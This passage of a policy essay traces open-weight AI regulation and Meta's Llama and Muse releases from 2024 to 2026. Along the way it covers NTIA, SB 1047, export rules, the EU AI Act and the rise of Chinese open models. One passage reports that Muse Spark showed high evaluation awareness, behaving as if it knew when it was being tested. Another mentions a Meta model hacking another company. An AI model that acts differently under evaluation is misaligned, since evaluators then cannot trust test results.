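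Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, made much more serious accusations when she testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 9 April 2025. She said the company had briefed Chinese officials from 2015 on new technologies, including AI, to help China compete with American companies. She drew a "straight line" from those briefings to the Chinese military's use of Llama, and said the model had also contributed to DeepSeek, the developer whose success had startled Washington that January. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims". It said its past interest in entering the Chinese market was public knowledge and that it does not operate its services there.

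Wynn-Williams was in a position to know about briefings in 2015, but she left the company in 2017, more than five years before the first Llama, so what she said about the model was inference. That inference isn't needed to explain ChatBIT, because its researchers could use a model already circulating online without help from Meta's executives.

### The Commerce Department chooses to monitor

The federal government set out its position on open weights on 30 July 2024, a week after the release, in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The report came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy. President Biden had ordered the study in October 2023, and 332 individuals and organisations submitted comments.

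NTIA assessed marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already pose. A risk had to meet three conditions to count:

- It is greater when people can download the weights than when a comparable model is closed.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, or from smaller AI models.
- It comes from future releases, over and above the open models already in circulation, because nobody can recall those.

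Meta's uplift studies addressed only the second condition, because they compared people using Llama with people using the internet. Under the third condition, 405B became part of the baseline once it was online, so risk could build up gradually, as OpenAI's researchers later warned. NTIA cautioned that it was not necessarily wise to release an unsafe model just because equally unsafe ones already existed.

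NTIA said Chinese developers could take an open American model, skip the cost of training one and spend the money on products or military applications. That would undercut American export controls on advanced chips, which are meant to make such training difficult. American developers would not know, because anyone can run an open model privately. OpenAI told NTIA that it had disrupted hackers linked to foreign governments who were using ChatGPT, which it could do partly because the model was closed. NTIA noted that these hackers had used a closed model even though open ones were available. But it also said free American models might keep other countries from adopting Chinese ones. NTIA concluded that nobody knew how much open models added to China's military research.

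NTIA reached a similar conclusion overall, that the evidence showed neither that restrictions were warranted nor that they never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance for each risk, and consider restrictions once the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits.

An appendix illustrates how this might work for a model that helps someone build a weapon. Officials would ask how much training the person still needs and how hard the materials are to get. If the person needs a specialised doctorate and the materials come from a lightly regulated supplier, the government would do nothing. If a master's degree is enough and the supplier faces no legal restrictions, it would consider restricting either the materials or that class of models. If an average person could build the weapon even with heavily regulated materials,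 the only option would be to restrict the models. These cases are illustrative, and NTIA set no actual thresholds.

The plan relied on having enough warning. NTIA expected open models to acquire the abilities of the best closed ones after a delay, which it called the "policymaking runway", and wanted officials to use that time to test the closed models. 405B shows how short the delay could be. It roughly matched an earlier version of GPT-4 about sixteen months after OpenAI introduced GPT-4, and came close to GPT-4o little more than two months after that model's introduction.

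NTIA admitted in its *Recommendations* that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks. It also acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might appear only after the model's release. Monitoring was still a reasonable choice in July 2024, when NTIA could find no model, open or closed, that gave more help with such weapons than the internet did. But that choice committed the government to building the capacity to monitor, and President Trump revoked Biden's order less than six months later, on 20 January 2025.

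### California's bill and the question of modified models

California's legislature tried to set binding rules instead. State senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, undergo yearly audits and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who did not comply.

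The bill's compute threshold was about 2.6 times what Meta had used for 405B, so the bill would not have applied to that model. Zvi expected the bill to apply to the largest Llama 4 model. Meta was therefore defending its next releases when it wrote to Wiener in June 2024 to oppose the bill. It argued that the bill would endanger open-source AI by making developers responsible for what other people did with their models.

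The final text assigned responsibility according to the amount of further training. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of the result. Below that level, the original developer still had to take reasonable care over modified copies too. The compute threshold is nearly 80% of the compute used to train 405B, far more than anyone needs to remove safety tuning, so the original developer's duty would have covered almost any misuse of an open model.

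Meta had a real grievance, since a company that publishes weights cannot supervise everyone who alters them. Wiener's amendments had reduced the burden. The shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, and harm did not count if it came from information an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere, a test similar to NTIA's second condition. The bill also required developers to take reasonable care rather than making them liable for every harm, and a developer can allow for altered copies before release. But for a model that is dangerous without its safety tuning, reasonable care might well have meant keeping the weights private. Meta and the bill's supporters both understood this but disagreed about whether it was a fault in the bill.

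The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. NTIA had also noted that Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 outscored the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a number of benchmarks. Such progress is a better reason to revise a threshold regularly than to have none, since the most capable models in any year still tend to be expensive.

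### The diffusion rule and the compute thresholds

On 15 January 2025, in the Biden administration's last week, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce Department's export-control office, published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it concerned chips, but it also introduced the first American export controls on model weights. According to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, companies would need a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more. The bureau would presume approval for a list of close partners, such as Britain and Japan, and refusal for everyone else.

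Open weights were exempt from the rule because American export regulations do not cover published technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security also judged that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of open models outweighed their risks. Yet in its press release the bureau had warned that, as models improved, wider access to them would help malicious actors develop chemical and biological weapons and carry out cyberattacks, and a public download gives the widest access possible. A company would have needed permission to send the weights of a powerful closed model to a data centre in India, but could have posted the same weights online without permission.

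The rule also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than the most advanced open one. This was sensible, since there is little point in restricting a model when people can download a better one. But it meant that if Meta had published a model trained with, say, 2 × 10^26 operations, its competitors' closed models trained with less compute than that would have been exempt.

Llama 3.1 405B itself was too small to have this effect. Someone building on it would have had to add more than 6 × 10^25 operations to reach the threshold, over one and a half times as many as Meta used to train the original.

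The Bureau of Industry and Security gave exporters 120 days to comply. On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It objected that the rule would burden American companies and offend the many countries left off the list of close partners. These objections mainly concerned the chip controls, and the exemption for open weights had little to do with the decision. Later federal policy kept a similar exemption. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the government's voluntary framework for vetting advanced models still excluded open-weight ones in August 2026, though officials were considering a change.

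All the American measures set their threshold at 10^26 operations. The European Union chose a lower one:

| Measure | Threshold (operations) | Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25) | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biden's executive order (reporting to the government) | 10^26 | below | revoked, January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | 10^26, and over $100 million | below | vetoed, September 2024 |
| AI diffusion rule | 10^26, closed models only | below, and exempt as an open model | rescission announced, May 2025 |
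| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 3.8 times above | in force since August 2024 |

Under the two-level system in the Center for AI Policy's model bill, 405B would have needed registration and basic testing, but not the full licence required at 10^26.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", though the developer may contest this. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. These duties took effect in August 2025, but developers of models already on the market, such as 405B, had until August 2027 to comply, three years after people could first download its weights.

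## Chinese open-weight models and Meta's changes of course, 2025 to 2026

Chinese companies took the lead in open-weight models within six months of 405B's release. DeepSeek, which a Chinese hedge fund owns, put the weights of DeepSeek-V3 online in late December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it added R1, a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek reported these scores, in per cent:

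| Test | Subject | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | exam questions in many fields | 88.6 | 88.5 | 90.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | a harder version of MMLU | 73.3 | 75.9 | 84.0 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 51.1 | 59.1 | 71.5 |
| MATH (500 problems) | competition mathematics | 73.8 | 90.2 | 97.3 |
| AIME 2024 | harder competition mathematics | 23.3 | 39.2 | 79.8 |

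V3 matched 405B on MMLU, where there was little room left to improve, but was clearly better at science and mathematics. R1 was further ahead still, although it may write thousands of words of working before answering, which makes each answer more expensive.

V3 was also much cheaper to train. It has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. V3 uses about 37 billion, while 405B uses all of its parameters every time. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was roughly

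6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

or less than a tenth of 405B's. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Meta had reported 30.8 million hours on H100s for 405B, which would cost about $62 million at the same rate. DeepSeek's figure covers only the final training run, without salaries or earlier experiments, so it is misleading to set it against an American company's whole AI budget. But the comparison between the two runs is reasonable, and it was bad news for anyone regulating by compute. V3 was the better model, yet it fell below even the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, which 405B had exceeded almost four times over.

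DeepSeek also used Llama. It collected about 800,000 examples of worked solutions and other answers, with most of the reasoning examples coming from R1, and used them to fine-tune six smaller models, two Llama models and four of Alibaba's Qwen models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama then scored 94.5 on the MATH problems and 65.2 on GPQA, well above 405B. Zvi had expected distillation from 405B to be the main practical effect of Meta's release, but here an American model was trained on a Chinese model's output. DeepSeek named the result DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, although Meta's licence requires such names to begin with "Llama".

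Llama made a limited contribution to DeepSeek's own models, a subject Wynn-Williams had raised in the Senate. DeepSeek's first language model largely followed Llama's published design, but V3 has a different design, and DeepSeek trained it from scratch.

Other Chinese developers followed. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, and in July Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 and Zhipu AI released GLM-4.5. Their successors were still ahead in autumn 2026. Lambert (2026) wrote in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without two American releases that October, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

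### How far open models trail closed ones

To measure the lag, researchers take an open model's score and look up when a closed model first reached it. The rule, as yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives it, is

lag = D − T

where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. By this rule Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a widely used index in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind, because GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model of the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. So the lag shows how long ago closed models stood where open ones stand now, and open models may need more or less time than that to catch up with today's frontier.

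The research group Epoch AI applies the same idea to its Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale by estimating each test's difficulty and each model's ability. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months and 8 points since January. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points, so open models had kept pace with the frontier but had not narrowed the gap.

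The lag is longer in hacking, which matters more for safety. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the British government's AI institute estimated it at four to seven months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months and ranked Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as the strongest open model. General averages may also overstate open models' abilities, since developers can tune a model to public tests. If these estimates are right, the "policymaking runway" that NTIA hoped to use for testing is about half a year long.

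### Llama 4 and the turn to closed models

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. Both were mixture-of-experts models, like DeepSeek's. Meta also previewed a much larger model, Behemoth, but later postponed it. Meta had advertised a high ranking for Maverick on LMArena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, but that ranking belonged to a version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked far lower.

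Critics also alleged that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the answers to benchmark questions. A Meta executive replied that month, "that's simply not true and we would never do that" (Fortune, 2026). Nobody has proved the allegation, but Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

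Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI work. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, according to *Life After Llama*. Wang's new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, later built a new family of models called Muse.

In *Personal Superintelligence*, a short Meta statement dated 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, was "now in sight". He still wanted its benefits shared as broadly as possible, but said Meta would have to be careful about what it opened because he expected "novel safety concerns". In the statement, he did not say which models Meta would keep closed.

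Meta released the first Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 without its weights. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* called it the company's first AI model without open weights. Meta offered developers only a private preview for selected partners. Fortune (2026) observed that this made the model even more proprietary than its rivals' paid models. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

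### The second essay

Four months later Meta returned to open release. On 10 August 2026 it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a personal computer, and promised to release the weights of the stronger Muse Spark 1.2. The same day Zuckerberg published a roughly 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that the greatest danger of superintelligence is that a few companies, governments or AI systems might control it, and that the remedy is to give it to everyone so that people and institutions check one another.

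This develops the argument of his 2024 essay, in which he expected large institutions to keep small wrongdoers in check by running similar models on more computers. In 2026 he repeated this but made the important addition that "in some cases they'll have more advanced models as well". Zvi had objected to the first essay because giving attackers and defenders the same model removes the defenders' advantage. A better model for the defenders would restore some of that advantage, but only if somebody keeps it from the attackers, which is an argument for holding back the strongest weights.

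Zuckerberg applied the same reasoning to hacking. He wrote that one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but that if everyone had one, they would use it to secure their systems. That may be true in the long run for software that its owners keep up to date, but it does little for a hospital that installs fixes a year late. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, noted that the essay came days after one of Meta's own models had hacked another company.

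He was more cautious about biology, where he admitted there are few precedents. He proposed tighter control of dangerous materials and faster approval of treatments, and said that if harmful examples begin to appear, "we should adjust our strategy". Once a developer has released an open model, it can adjust only its later releases.

The essay added commitments and proposals that were not in the 2024 one. Zuckerberg said that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. He suggested that leading developers give the government versions of their models during training, so that officials could find and fix weaknesses in critical systems before release. He promised less on open models than before, writing that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon".

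### Muse Spark Open and Muse Wonder

Meta soon had to decide which models to release openly. In early September it released Muse Spark 1.3 without deciding whether to publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 12 October it introduced Muse Wonder and the more powerful Muse Wonder Full, available only through Meta's own services. Three days later it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion for each token.

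Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, reported Wang as saying that Meta will usually keep its strongest models closed "because of both safety and capabilities". Wang did not explain what he meant by "capabilities". Another possible motive is commercial. In 2024 Meta earned nothing from selling access to its models and could undercut OpenAI by giving Llama away. By October 2026 it was selling developers access to Muse Wonder, and AsiaOne's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) described subscriptions as a possible new source of income to justify Meta's spending on AI. Zuckerberg had once suggested that closed developers warn about open models because they make their money by selling access, as Meta now does with Muse Wonder.

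Constantin thought Wang had come close to contradicting Zuckerberg, who had said on a podcast weeks earlier that it was "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them. The two positions are compatible, because the August essay warned against laboratories keeping powerful models for themselves, and Meta lets customers use Wonder. But customer access is a much weaker kind of openness than Zuckerberg defended in 2024, when he wanted developers to be free of any gatekeeper.

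Meta had presented 405B as the first open model at the frontier, but its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) ranked Spark Open first only among American open models. Lambert placed Spark Open above GLM-5.2, near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and behind GLM-5.3, released in August, and Kimi K3, released in July. He estimated that the October releases had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. On standard benchmarks, he put Wonder behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and about level with the best models from OpenAI and Google.

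Spark Open is easier to run than 405B was. Each token needs about a tenth of the computation, and Meta demonstrated the model on two Apple desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each. At one byte per parameter, the weights take 816 GB, which fits in the two computers' combined 1,024 GB.

Before the release, Meta gave the model extra safety tuning. Lambert thought the model was probably Muse Spark 1.2 with this tuning added, which lowered its score by about one point on the index he used. Meta also said that it had evaluated the model for the most severe risks and that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's scaling framework. It published detailed results with the weights and promised a full evaluation report later. Meta should have published the full report first, because nobody can reverse the release. Meta did not say in the announcement whether it had retrained the model in dangerous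 fields to find the upper limit of its capabilities, as the framework requires.

Such tests also call for caution because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in use. Meta disclosed in its safety report on the first Muse Spark that the firm Apollo Research had found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had yet seen, meaning that the model often recognised when someone was testing it.

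Spark Open probably still added little risk, because anyone could already download stronger Chinese models. When Meta released 405B in July 2024, there were no stronger Chinese models to download.

Meta's terms for Spark Open are stricter than its terms for 405B about which companies need separate permission. The Llama 3.1 licence required it only of companies with more than 700 million monthly users. According to Lambert, the new licence requires it of companies that deploy the model and take in more than $20 million a month across their whole business. They must also display "Built with Muse" and follow a list of permitted uses. These conditions extend to the model's outputs, so Lambert was unsure whether developers could safely train other models on those outputs. He expected many to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations. Muse Glimmer, by contrast, has a standard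 open-source licence, Apache 2.0.

Constantin argued that the EU's AI Act rewards Meta's split between open and closed models through its exemption for open-source models without systemic risk. Glimmer may benefit, but Spark Open probably will not, because a licence that excludes larger businesses is hard to call free and open. Spark Open would also exceed the threshold for systemic risk if Meta trained it on more than about 40 trillion tokens.

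### Washington and distillation

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, a year to the day after the release of 405B. The plan backed open-source and open-weight models on the grounds that they had geopolitical value, since they could become global standards in some areas of business and research. It left developers to decide whether to open their models, and proposed making it easier for start-ups and academics to get computing power. This was close to what Zuckerberg had asked for in 2024, but by July 2025 the leading open models were Chinese.

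In 2026 the argument moved to how the Chinese companies had caught up. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, and that the Trump administration had vowed to crack down on Chinese companies that distilled American models. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied the government for help against large-scale distillation.

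Zuckerberg took the other side in his August essay. He wrote that all models derive from human knowledge and that developers should be free to "learn from anything you can observe". He complained that American developers face restrictions on training data that their foreign competitors do not, and said the United States could not lead in open models if it restricted distillation as well. He also opposed barring Americans from foreign open models because he thought a ban would leave them with worse AI and concentrate power.

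His argument is strongest as a complaint about unequal rules, since an American company that obeys a ban loses ground to a Chinese one that does not. But he supported export controls on chips, which distillation weakens by letting a company get some of the results of frontier training without paying for it. Meta also stands to gain from a permissive rule, because a company trying to catch up gains more from its rivals' outputs than a leader does. And the new Muse licence puts conditions on outputs that give other developers less freedom than he argues for in the essay.

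A crackdown on distillation can work only for closed models, whose developers can spot suspicious customers and cut them off. A company that downloads Spark Open can collect as many answers as it likes without Meta knowing.

Washington had not settled how to treat open weights, and its voluntary vetting framework still left them out in August 2026. Anthropic opposed a ban on open models but wanted safety testing for all models, according to a headline listed in Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. The case for including open models is that their release can't be undone, so it is odd to exempt them from checks made before release. The case against a fixed review, made in Zuckerberg's essay, is that American developers could lose their lead if they are delayed by even a month while work on foreign models continues. That objection is weaker for a model like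 Spark Open, which was already behind Chinese models two and three months old.

### The 2024 forecasts

Llama 4 trailed the leading closed models in 2025, although Zuckerberg had expected Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry starting that year. In 2026 Meta put its main effort into Muse. At its launch, even Muse Wonder, which is neither a Llama model nor open, was behind Anthropic's best model.

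Zuckerberg's forecast that Llama would become the industry's standard model looked plausible for a few months, and DeepSeek's choice of Llama for its distilled models shows how widely developers knew it. But by the autumn of 2025, developers had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more often than Llama from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights. Lambert found that Western open models still attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and quality, so Meta could win back some developers with Muse.

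Zuckerberg also expected most developers to begin using mainly open models after the release of Llama 3.1. The available figures contradict this, though they are a year old and measure different things. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that open models had 11% of business use, down from 19% a year earlier. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch easily between models, open models handled about a third of the text. Lambert described fast-growing demand for open models in 2026, and Wang predicted that most of the world's AI will run on them, but this was still a prediction more than two years after Llama 3.1's release.

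He was more accurate, at least in part, in warning that confining Americans to closed models would make the United States less likely to lead. American companies kept the overall lead with closed models but lost the lead in open ones, even though nobody had stopped Meta from releasing its weights.
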